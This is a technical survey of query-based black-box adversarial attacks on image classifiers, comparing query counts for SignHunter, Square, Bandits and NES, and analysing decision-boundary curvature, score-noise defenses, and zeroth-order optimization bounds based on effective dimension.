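SignHunter, published in *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), averages 579 queries on ImageNet. That is too few to recover the sign of every gradient component, so exact sign recovery can't explain why attacks need so few queries, and an attack doesn't need most of the sign bits.

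### Correct signs and the size of the budget

In the partial-sign experiment described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues took one step of 0.05 using the correct gradient signs for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct.

Suppose a fraction p of the estimated signs are correct, and the errors are unrelated to the size of the gradient's components. On a linear loss, the correct signs contribute p of the maximum gain and the wrong signs subtract 1 − p, so the step achieves 2p − 1 of the maximum. This is 0.2 for p = 0.6 and zero for random guessing, where p = 0.5.

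The experimenters read the correct signs off the true gradient, so this doesn't show that signs are easy to find. On a gradient without structure, getting a fifth of the maximum gain takes k ≈ 0.2²d random probes, or about 10,700 for Inception-v3, far more than most attacks use. After 512 queries, close to its ImageNet average, SignHunter has chosen signs for 256 blocks. On an unstructured gradient with roughly Gaussian components, this would give 3% of the maximum gain, with only about 51% of the signs correct. SignHunter must therefore benefit from very large slack, structure in the gradient, or both.

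Varying the perturbation budget ε helps to test whether slack explains why attacks need few queries. On a linear loss, the sign vector is the same for every ε, so an attack that had to find a fixed share of the signs would need as many queries at a small budget as at a large one. If slack is the explanation, the number of queries should instead grow with 1/ε².

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an attack that also searches the corners of the box. The attack was run at ε = 0.05 and at ε = 4/255, a budget 3.2 times smaller, for which the formula predicts a tenfold increase in queries. The average number of queries rose 14-fold on VGG-16 (from 31 to 424), ninefold on ResNet-50 (from 73 to 652) and fivefold on Inception-v3 (from 197 to 1,013). The Inception-v3 figure leaves out the 5.4% of images on which the attack failed at the smaller budget.

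The query count of Moon and colleagues' attack depended less on ε. The median rose from 237 queries at ε = 0.05 to 1,249 at ε = 0.01, about a fivefold increase, while the formula predicts a 25-fold one. The success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.3%, so the median at ε = 0.01 leaves out many of the hardest images. The attack also starts by testing large blocks one by one, which takes a similar number of queries at any ε.

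Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that, across methods, images far from the decision boundary need more queries. An attack with a fixed query budget therefore has fewer queries to spare on these images.

The partial-sign result is weaker than slack alone would predict. Moon and colleagues' white-box attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.5% of images at ε = 0.01, so at ε = 0.05 nearly every image has a slack of at least 5. If the margin were linear, a step with a fifth of the maximum gain would fool the network on nearly every image, but Ilyas and colleagues measured only about 60%. They may have used a different network, but the loss probably also curves over a single step this long, so the rule 2p − 1 overstates the effect.

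Ilyas and colleagues also tried getting the signs right for the largest derivatives instead of for a random selection, which makes the attack much easier. If the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, the largest 20% account for 44% of their total magnitude, so correct signs for those keep 44% of the gain, compared with 20% for a random selection of the same size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated this test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that correct signs for the top 30% fooled each network on about 70% of images.

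Under this condition, the attacker has the signs and also knows which derivatives are largest. Finding the largest ones by finite differences would take one query per pixel value. The extra information would matter little if all derivatives were about the same size, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found the magnitudes fairly concentrated on most images, though widely spread on some.

### Searching the corners without gradient estimates

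An attacker can also search the corners of the box without trying to estimate the gradient or its signs. Moon and colleagues treat the task as choosing a set of pixel values to raise by ε, while lowering all the others by ε. On ImageNet their attack works as follows:

1. Divide a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32 in each color channel, which gives 192 blocks, all starting at −ε.
2. Measure how much raising each block to +ε increases the loss, and raise the blocks with the largest positive gains first.
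3. Lower any raised block again if that now increases the loss.
4. Split every block into four and repeat.

If the loss is linear, the gain from one block doesn't depend on the others, so testing each block once finds the best pattern at that block size. For real networks, Moon and colleagues hope for diminishing returns, where raising a block helps less after others have been raised. Earlier measurements are then upper limits on the current gains, so the attack only has to retest the most promising blocks. They give a two-pixel example in which this property fails, but on CIFAR-10 the search still reached losses similar to those of white-box projected gradient descent. Most attacks end while the blocks are still large.

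The Square attack is simpler still. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of +ε or −ε in every color channel. At each step it picks a square at a random position, gives the whole square a new random sign in each channel, and keeps the change if the margin falls, without checking whether any individual sign is right. Each square covers 5% of the image at first, and the size shrinks on a fixed schedule.

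The table compares attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, with caps of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The NES figures come from Moon and colleagues, and the others come from Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Attack | Untargeted failures | Untargeted mean | Untargeted median | Targeted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 19.7% | 1,660 | 900 | 16,284 |
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 25,341 |
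| Moon and colleagues | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 7,184 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 8,814 |
| Square | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 4,584 |

The three corner searches beat both attacks that estimate gradients. One reason is that each query in a corner search tries a full-strength change to the image, so the attack ends as soon as one crosses the decision boundary. NES uses most of its queries on tiny changes that only measure slopes. On VGG-16, the Square attack's median was one query, so its initial random stripes alone fooled the network on about half of the images.

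Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with several variants of the Square attack to measure how much each part of the attack contributes. All the variants succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Random positions | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
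| Random positions | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The first variant uses no spatial structure and averages 393 queries, about 380 times fewer than estimating the full gradient would take. Adding squares, shared signs and stripes reduces the average by only another factor of about five, so most of the saving on this network requires no assumption about smoothness.

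Sharing a sign across neighboring pixels helps because their derivatives are similar. If all the derivatives in an h × h square equal a, changing every pixel by 2ε in the same direction changes a linear loss by 2εh²a. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about 2εha, which is h times smaller.

This advantage would reverse if the gradient alternated like a checkerboard, because every 2 × 2 square with a single sign would leave the loss unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues could therefore prove convergence only for the variant with independent signs, although it performs worse in practice.

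### Signs under an ℓ2 budget

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation on a linear loss points along the gradient itself, so magnitudes matter. An attacker who knows only the signs can change every pixel value by ε/√d, which gives a perturbation of length ε. Compared with the best perturbation of that length, the gain is

‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂)

This ratio is 1 if all the magnitudes are equal and about 0.80 if the derivatives are Gaussian. It falls to 0.32 if a tenth of the derivatives have equal magnitudes and the rest are zero. For a roughly Gaussian gradient, using only the signs would therefore lose about a fifth of the gain.

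On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 5, SignHunter failed on 23% of images and averaged 1,986 queries on the rest, while Bandits failed on 11% and averaged 1,636. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the cap, SignHunter used about 1.5 times as many queries as Bandits, whereas under ℓ∞ it had used about half as many. NES failed more often than either, on 42% of images.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly explain that changing every pixel equally uses up an ℓ2 budget quickly. An ℓ2 budget of 5 spread evenly over 268,203 values lets each change by only 0.0097, about a fifth of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. SignHunter's ℓ2 attack is therefore an ℓ∞ attack with a much smaller budget. Moon and colleagues' corner search had results similar to SignHunter's ℓ2 results when it attacked Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. It succeeded 81.3% of the time and used 2,141 queries on average. The smaller budget is therefore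 enough to explain SignHunter's decline.

Attacks do better when they can change some pixels more than others, even if the perturbation's ℓ2 length is about the same. In Moon and colleagues' tests, Bandits succeeded on 72.4% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, where changing every pixel value by the full budget gives an ℓ2 length of 5.2. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that it succeeded on 89% with an ℓ2 budget of 5. The two papers tuned Bandits separately, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

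On some networks, an attack that searches only corners almost always fails. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, SignHunter can change each of the 784 pixels by only 0.11, well within that limit. It left accuracy at 93.8%, while the ℓ2 version of the Square attack reduced it to 0.6%.

That version concentrates the perturbation in square windows, each with a bright and a dark center, instead of searching corners. It reduces the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in one window to strengthen another. On ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, it averaged 616 queries and failed on 0.7% of images. Giving every pixel in a window its own random sign raised the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate to 3.3%, so it still helps for neighboring pixels to share a sign, even where equal magnitudes are a handicap.

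## Smoothness of the loss and flatness of the decision boundary

A smooth loss makes attacks easier because a slope stays useful after the attacker has measured it, but smoothness alone can't stop the number of queries from depending on the input dimension d. A linear loss f(x) = g·x + b has a constant gradient, so it is as smooth as a loss can be. An attacker who doesn't know g and b still needs d + 1 queries to learn them exactly, because there are d + 1 unknowns and each query gives one equation.

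### Four kinds of smoothness

"Smooth" can refer to four different properties:

- The loss has a bounded gradient if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L₀‖x − y‖ for all x and y. This protects the classifier, because it limits what one step can achieve. If the margin has this property, the boundary is at least m(x)/L₀ away.
- The gradient changes slowly if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L₁‖x − y‖. A slope that an attacker measures over a distance h is then wrong by at most L₁h/2.
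- The decision boundary is flat if its normal hardly turns along it. Let F be the difference between two classes' scores and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature at a boundary point z along a tangent direction v of length 1 is vᵀHv/‖∇F(z)‖. A flat boundary doesn't recede when the attacker moves sideways.
- The loss is nearly linear within the budget if f(x + u) differs from f(x) + ∇f(x)·u by much less than ε‖∇f(x)‖ for every perturbation u of length up to ε. The formula k ≈ d(r/ε)² relies on this property.

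A classifier can have some of these properties without the others. The score tanh(1000 w·x) has a perfectly flat boundary, but its gradient is almost zero a short distance away, so an attacker who sees rounded scores measures no slope there. A ReLU network has no finite L₁ because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but if the jumps are small, the network can still be nearly linear across the whole budget.

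### What smoothness removes from the worst-case bounds

Javeri and colleagues' d³ bound for gradient-estimating attacks assumes only a bounded gradient. Their proof replaces the loss at each point with its average over a small Gaussian cloud around that point. The averaged loss has a slowly changing gradient, but its L₁ grows in proportion to d if the cloud is small enough to keep the average close to the original loss.

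The other two factors of d come from estimating the gradient with one random direction u. If we assume only that the gradient is bounded, the bound must cover the steepest possible slope along every u, and the estimate's mean squared length can reach about d²L₀². For a linear loss it is only (d + 2)‖g‖², because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Assuming that the gradient changes slowly thus reduces the bound from d³ to d, but not below d.

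Lower bounds confirm that the last factor is necessary in the worst case. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that with two queries per step, reaching a fixed accuracy requires a number of steps proportional to d, and that this many steps are enough. *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023) achieves linear growth in d for rough, nonconvex losses and notes that this is optimal even for smooth ones. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) proves that a dimension factor remains even for very smooth functions with a single bowl-shaped minimum.

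Some of these results assume noisy function values, whereas an undefended classifier returns nearly exact scores. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that, even with exact values, minimizing convex functions made of k linear pieces well takes at least about dk/log(ek) queries, which is nearly d per piece. A smoother loss can be thought of as having fewer pieces, so the attacker has fewer gradients to learn, but each gradient still takes as many queries as before.

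The hardest losses to attack are those whose gradient keeps changing as the attacker moves. The proof in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (2026) requires a function on which the algorithm needs a new round of queries at each stage, with the number of queries per round depending on the dimension. A trained classifier's loss may not behave this way along an attack path.

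### Longer probes and persistent gradients

If each score contains an error of up to τ, from rounding or noise, the slope measured over a distance h is wrong by up to 2τ/h. Curvature, bounded by L₁, adds an error of at most L₁h/2. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at h = 2√(τ/L₁), where it equals 2√(τL₁). A smoother loss has a smaller L₁, so the attacker can measure over a longer distance and tolerate more noise.

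Actual attacks use quite long probes. NES changes each pixel value by about 0.001, but over the 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3 this gives a Euclidean length of about 0.52, more than the median boundary distance of 0.32 given earlier for that network. The slopes are still usable because the probes point in random directions. For a probe of length h along a unit vector v, the curvature error in the slope is hvᵀHv/2, where H is the Hessian. Its average over random directions is h times the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by 2d, where d is the number of inputs, so a few strongly curved directions hardly affect it.

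To measure how quickly the gradient changes during an attack, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient after every step. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they remained clearly correlated even when a single step had length 4.0, which equals a typical ℓ2 budget for the whole attack. However, NES steps are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so this experiment mostly shows how the gradient changes along random directions. It may change faster along the directions that most affect the classifier's output.

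One version of the Bandits attack carries its gradient estimate from step to step but doesn't use tiles of neighboring pixels, so it shows how much an attacker gains from reusing old gradients alone. The table compares mean queries on the images where NES succeeded.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ2 queries | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 2,938 | 22.2% | 34.4% |
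| Bandits, remembered gradient only | 1,214 | 2,421 | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Bandits, remembered gradient and tiles | 703 | 999 | 4.6% | 15.5% |

Reusing earlier gradient estimates cut queries by 30% under ℓ∞ and 18% under ℓ2, less than adding tiling did afterward. The linear model predicts a small gain because the perturbation that NES builds up already combines its earlier estimates.

### The few directions in which boundaries curve

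Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of two convolutional networks' decision boundaries at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the principal curvatures, which are the curvatures along perpendicular tangent directions chosen to pick out the most curved ones. The great majority were close to zero, and the rest were more often negative than positive. Negative curvature means the boundary bends around the image's own region, so an attacker who moves sideways from the nearest boundary point crosses the boundary.

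The decision boundary curves strongly in many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues took the directions of greatest curvature at 100 training images, combined them into a 200-dimensional subspace, and found that the boundary also curved strongly along the subspace's leading directions near new images. The networks were much more sensitive to noise inside this subspace than to noise perpendicular to it.

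The subspace also contained a large part of the adversarial perturbations. Projecting them onto the subspace kept 64% of their length for one network (41% of the squared length) and 60% for the other (36%), compared with 25% for random noise (6%). The formula k ≈ (m/s)(r/ε)² implies that an attacker who knew the subspace would need about a sixth as many probes as one who searched all 3,072 dimensions. This saving comes from knowing where to search, and a flat boundary would not provide it.

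*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) interprets the curved directions as the features a network uses to recognize classes. Along the flat directions, the class scores hardly change over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so an attacker gains little by moving in those directions, even if a linear approximation is accurate there.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues corrected errors in earlier curvature formulas and measured the curvature of decision boundaries near CIFAR-10 test images. For each of 100 images, they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones. They also confirmed that naturally trained networks tend to have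 negatively curved boundaries near natural images.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over the 50 directions, which flat boundaries can't explain. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If these were flat, nine directions would span their normals, and every later direction would run parallel to all nine boundaries and never reach one. Because the search is approximate and has to keep pixel values within their allowed range, a few more directions might still reach a boundary, but probably at rapidly growing distances.

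These results are compatible with the 2016 finding by Fawzi and colleagues that the flat-boundary prediction holds closely in random subspaces, because most directions in a random subspace are flat. So a flat boundary is a good approximation for an attacker who probes at random, but a poor one for an attacker who already knows the sensitive directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* likewise finds that a flat model gives too large a bound on the length of universal perturbations.

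Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter and moves it farther from the inputs. SignHunter's results on CIFAR-10 showed that adversarially trained networks take more queries to attack. The greater distance therefore outweighs any benefit to the attacker from the flatter boundary, and flatness is not the main reason for low query counts.

### Nearly linear random networks

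Theorists have proved that near-linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find in networks with random weights. The argument starts with a random linear function w·x in d dimensions. Because w is nearly perpendicular to any fixed x, the output typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change its sign.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that the same distance applies to most random ReLU networks whose layers narrow toward the output. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds the perturbation. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step is enough for two-layer networks, even very wide ones. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other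 activation functions and to more layers.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved it for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Their proof has to deal with the jumps in the gradient:

1. At a fixed input of length √d, the output is at most a constant and the gradient's length is at least a constant.
2. Between x and a nearby point y, the gradient changes by a sum of terms, one for each hidden layer. Each term depends on which ReLU units in that layer switch on or off.
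3. In wide networks, all of these terms are small, for every y in a ball around x. The narrowest earlier layer determines how many points the proof has to check.
4. The gradient is therefore almost constant in the ball, which is large compared with the distance to the boundary, and a single gradient step changes the output's sign.

The proof requires extremely wide networks. With one hidden layer and an input of 150,528 values, the network needs more than 10²⁵⁰ units to meet the proof's condition, even if an unspecified constant is only 1. Bartlett and colleagues also show that very deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, and *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) finds that the boundaries of random networks can become exponentially more curved with depth. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

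The predicted distance is nevertheless realistic. For pixel values between 0 and 1, ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is around 0.5 for a typical image. The median untargeted distances given earlier for standard ImageNet networks were 0.09 to 0.32. Constants in the theorems could change the prediction by a large factor, so only its order of magnitude is informative.

Combining this distance with the formula for random probing gives

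k ≈ d(r/ε)² ≈ (‖x‖/ε)²

When the budget is a fixed percentage of the image's length, the dimension cancels and the number of probes is the same at any resolution. An image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and 150,528 inputs has a length of about 194, so a budget of 4 gives about 2,350 probes. The number stays the same because a random linear function's boundary is close relative to the length of the input, which creates a large slack that near-linearity lets the attacker use.

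### Defenses that disturb the scores

If attacks depend on slopes that remain valid over some distance, making the scores noisy or misleading should increase the number of queries they need. The simplest defense adds Gaussian noise to the image before the network classifies it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that finite differences then no longer converge to the true gradient. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) points out that the defender can't add too much noise, because the classifier must still label ordinary images correctly.

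On a linear loss, noise of size 0.01 per pixel value causes an error about seven times the size of the signal in a two-sided NES measurement with probes of 0.001. The attacker can reduce this relative error by averaging repeated answers or using longer probes. Longer probes work only if the loss is nearly linear over that distance, so smoothness helps an attacker overcome noise.

Javeri and colleagues compared several defenses on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 1,000 queries. In the last column, each failure counts as 1,000 queries.

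| Defense | Bandits success | Square success | Floor on Square's mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 118 |
| Noise on the input | 41.5% | 80.5% | 339 |
| Noise on the logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) | 47.7% | 64.1% | 432 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 25.1% | 47.3% | 570 |
| Reversed local slopes (AAA) | 38.1% | 43.4% | 602 |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 696 |

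Input noise reduced Bandits' success much more than Square's. This is expected because Bandits measures small differences, while Square tries changes much larger than the noise. BruSLeAttack, which replaces whole pixels, even did slightly better with input noise (82.9%) than without it (79.8%).

The gradient-confusion defense, published in October 2026, alters the probabilities returned for every query without adding randomness. It keeps the top label unchanged but makes the gradient of the loss the attacker sees align poorly with the true gradient. On ImageNet images, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise, so ordinary users also get less accurate scores.

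Misalignment alone doesn't seem large enough to explain the defense's success. On a linear margin, following a gradient that is off by an angle θ multiplies the number of probes by 1/cos²θ. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles of about 25° to 28° during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, which would require only about a quarter more probes. They also prove that, for very small random steps, the attacker has at least a θ/π chance of misjudging whether a step helps, or about 15% at these angles. Yet Square failed on more than two-thirds of images with a query limit about nine times the average number it usually needs. The defense solves a new optimization problem for each query, and the scores it returns may jump between neighboring images, which would cause further errors.

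Adaptive attackers recovered part of their success against some defenses. Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptations of Square on an ImageNet vision transformer, one that averages repeated answers and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. Without a defense, Square succeeded on 97.9% of images. Against AAA, the better adaptation raised the success rate from 26.7% to 40.5%. Neither adaptation helped against gradient confusion, where the better one reached 30.1% and ordinary Square reached 33.8%. All these tests stopped at 1,000 queries, so they don't show how many more an attacker would need.

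An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the top label. Gradient confusion never changes that label, so a label-only attack receives the same answers with or without the defense. On a ResNet-50 with gradient confusion, the score-based attacks Bandits and SignHunter succeeded on 35.7% and 20.2% of images, far below the 97.5% given earlier for the label-only DPAttack with the same ℓ∞ budget and query cap.

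## Query bounds that replace input dimension with effective dimension

With a smooth loss, the worst-case query bound has only a single factor of the input dimension d, but lower bounds show that smoothness alone can't remove that factor. Theorists replace d with a smaller effective dimension by also assuming that the loss curves in few directions, varies only within a small subspace, or has a gradient with few large entries. These results come from general optimization, where the variables are usually unconstrained. An attacker has a limited perturbation budget, and some of the bounds give little information about attacks when that limit matters.

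### Where d enters the analysis

In its simplest form, random search draws a Gaussian direction u, measures the slope g·u of the loss along it, where g is the gradient, and moves the image by −η(g·u)u. If the gradient changes slowly, with constant L₁, the loss after this step is at most

f(x) − η(g·u)² + (L₁/2) η² (g·u)² ‖u‖²

The middle term is the progress, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. Over random directions, (g·u)² averages ‖g‖², while (g·u)²‖u‖² averages (d + 2)‖g‖². The best step size is therefore η = 1/(L₁(d + 2)), which lowers the loss on average by at least

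‖g‖² / (2L₁(d + 2))

A step along the true gradient guarantees d + 2 times as large a decrease in the loss as a step of random search. Random search must take small steps because nearly all of its movement is perpendicular to the gradient, and the analysis assumes that the loss may curve upward just as strongly in every perpendicular direction. But a random-search step takes two queries, while estimating the full gradient takes d + 1, so the total number of queries is of the same order for both methods. Random search needs at most about 2L₁(d + 2)Δ/δ² steps to bring the gradient's length down to δ, where L₁ bounds the loss's curvature and Δ is the starting loss minus its minimum.

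Suppose instead that the loss has the Hessian H along the step. The curvature term then contains uᵀHu in place of L₁‖u‖², and the average becomes

E[(g·u)² uᵀHu] = tr(H)‖g‖² + 2gᵀHg

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. If none is negative, the right-hand side is at most (tr(H) + 2‖H‖)‖g‖², where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The effective rank R = tr(H)/‖H‖ therefore replaces d in the guaranteed decrease. R equals d if the loss curves equally in all directions, and 1 if it curves in only one.

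R can be far smaller than d. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, R is 12.5 for d = 150,528, and random search can safely take steps about 10,000 times longer than the worst case allows. If they fall off as 1/√i, R is about 775. This argument holds whatever direction the gradient points in, so gradients don't have to be low-dimensional or sparse.

### Bounds based on curvature

Low effective rank became a common assumption through MeZO, a 2023 method that fine-tunes language models using only function values. MeZO's version of the assumption requires one matrix of low effective rank to bound the Hessian throughout a neighborhood whose size grows with d, and its analysis uses infinitely short probes. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the neighborhood and allows probes of finite length.

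They also let the search draw its probes from a subspace of dimension m. Their bound on the squared gradient length after T steps contains the terms R²/(aT) and m²/(dT), where a measures how much of the curvature lies in the subspace. In the best case, a is close to R and the bound is of order R/T. For a random subspace, a averages only (m/d)R, whether the subspace is built from random mixtures, random single coordinates or random blocks. Substituting this average gives Rd/(mT) and m²/(dT). Even with the best choice of m, the bound is then of order R^(2/3)d^(1/3)/T, which still depends on d. This dependence is probably a weakness of the theorem, because the calculation above gives R for a full-space search with very short probes.

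In *Converge Faster, Talk Less*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) present HiSo, a method that makes probes longer in flat directions and shorter in curved ones, so that the average step resembles a Newton step. They prove that its convergence rate depends on neither d nor L₁ if the effective rank is low and adjusting the probes this way evens out the curvature well enough.

Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, set out to explain why hundreds of random-search steps can be enough to find an adversarial image. They define a family of effective dimensions from the singular values σᵢ of the Hessian:

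ED_α = the largest value over all x of σ₁^α + σ₂^α + … + σ_d^α

When no eigenvalue is negative, ED₁ equals the trace, so ED₁/L₁ corresponds to R. For convex quadratic losses, ordinary random search comes within δ of the minimum after about ED₁/δ steps, compared with dL₁/δ in the older analysis. With momentum, the number of steps depends instead on ED_½, which gives more weight to small singular values.

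Most of the paper's other bounds can't explain a thousand-query attack. For strongly convex quadratics, where every eigenvalue is at least μ, the bound is of order ED₁/μ times a logarithm. But ED₁ is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it is at least dμ, and ED₁/μ is never below d. The bound does improve the dependence on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For general nonconvex losses, the bound is of order ED_½ δ^(−7/4) + dδ^(−3/2), whose second term also contains d. The guaranteed improvement per step for the method with momentum also includes a factor of 1/57,600, which is too small to be practical.

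### Losses that vary only in a hidden subspace

*Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Functions* (Cosson, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the gradients at all points lie in one subspace of dimension m. Equivalently, the loss has the form φ(Ax), where A is an m × d matrix, so it doesn't change when x moves perpendicular to the subspace. The approximate version allows part of the gradient to lie outside the subspace, as long as the length of that part is at most a fixed fraction of the full gradient's length plus a constant.

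One algorithm learns the subspace from full gradients at m points, then measures only m directional derivatives at each step. For nonconvex losses with input dimension d, it needs on the order of m/δ² + dm directional derivatives, compared with d/δ² for gradient descent. The dm term is too large for an attack, because even if m = 1, learning the subspace takes as many queries as estimating one full gradient.

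Random search benefits from a hidden m-dimensional subspace without learning it. The part of a Gaussian direction inside the subspace is itself a Gaussian direction in m dimensions. Because only that part affects the loss, the search behaves inside the subspace exactly like a random search of an m-dimensional problem, and m replaces the input dimension d in the original bound.

### Sparse gradients

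A gradient is s-sparse if at most s of its entries differ from zero. (Here s counts entries, whereas earlier it stood for a share of the gradient's squared length.) Finding the gradient then means finding s positions and s values, and compressed sensing can do both with far fewer than d measurements. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, use it as follows:

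1. Draw about s ln(d/s) probe directions, with a random +1 or −1 for every input.
2. Measure the slope along each one.
3. Search for the vector with at most s nonzero entries that fits the slopes best.
4. Move against that vector, and repeat from the new point.

For d = 150,528 and s = 100, this takes about 730 probes per step. The total is of order s log(d)/δ² for nonconvex losses. Each probe changes every input coordinate at once, so the proof also requires a bound on the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries.

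Step 3 is essential because sparsity doesn't help ordinary random search. In the descent inequality, the average of (g·u)²‖u‖² is (d + 2)‖g‖² whether g is sparse or dense. An earlier paper claimed that random search adapts to sparse gradients automatically, but Cai and colleagues found that the paper's proof works only if the gradient's large entries are in the same positions at every x. In that case the loss depends on only s inputs, so it varies only within a hidden subspace.

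*Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) reduces the number of queries per step to the order of s log log(d/s). Its method, GraCe, splits the inputs into random groups, most of which should contain no more than one input with a large gradient entry. Suppose a group has eight inputs and only the fifth affects the loss, with slope 2. Raising all eight by h changes the loss by 2h. Raising the first by h, the second by 2h and so on up to 8h changes it by 10h. The ratio of the two changes is 5, which identifies the fifth input. This takes three queries, including one at the starting point.

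When the other entries aren't zero, the ratio is less exact. GraCe therefore gives each input a random sign and labels whole blocks of inputs instead of single ones. It uses the ratio to identify the right block, discards the others, and divides the remaining inputs into smaller blocks. For the example with s = 100, the factor log(d/s) is 7.3 and log log(d/s) is 2.0, before constants.

Qiu and Tong assume only that, at every point, some s entries hold at least a fixed share of the gradient's squared length. However, the lemma on finding the large entry in a group requires that entry to exceed about 135 times the combined length of the others in the group. The older algorithm they improved required a factor of about 579,000.

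### Sign descent

Zeroth-order sign descent follows the signs of an estimated gradient, as NES attacks do under an ℓ∞ budget. In the bound that Qiu and Tong quote, with N one-direction estimates per step, the gradient's expected length after T steps is of order

d/√N + √(d/T)

The first term doesn't shrink with more steps, because taking signs turns random errors into a systematic bias. Under this bound, reaching length δ takes about d²/δ² estimates per step and d/δ² steps, or d³/δ⁴ queries in all. This is far worse than the bound for ordinary random search.

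Even when every sign is correct, the bound still depends on d in the worst case. A step of η in every input coordinate has squared length η²d, so the loss falls by at least η‖g‖₁ − (L₁/2)η²d, which is ‖g‖₁²/(2L₁d) at the best step size. If all the derivatives have the same magnitude, ‖g‖₁² equals d‖g‖², and sign descent guarantees the same decrease as gradient descent. If only one derivative is nonzero, the guaranteed decrease is d times smaller. Sign descent therefore suits dense gradients, while compressed sensing suits sparse ones. The rate doesn't apply to SignHunter or the Square attack, since neither takes the signs of an estimated gradient.

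### Rates and lower bounds

The table leaves out constants such as L₁ and Δ. The target is a gradient of length δ, except in the row for quadratics, where it is a loss within δ of the minimum.

| Assumption | Order of queries | Source | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient changes slowly | d/δ² | Standard analysis | Linear in d |
| Effective rank at most R | R/δ² in the best case | Park and colleagues | Linear in R |
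| Convex quadratic | ED₁/δ | Yue and colleagues | Linear in ED₁/L₁ |
| Hidden m-dimensional subspace, learned first | m/δ² + dm | Cosson and colleagues | Linear in m |
| Hidden m-dimensional subspace, random search | m/δ² | Descent inequality | Linear in m |
| s-sparse gradients | s log(d)/δ² | Cai and colleagues | s log(d/s) per gradient for fixed probes |
| s entries hold a fixed share | s log log(d/s)/δ² | Qiu and Tong | Order s per gradient |
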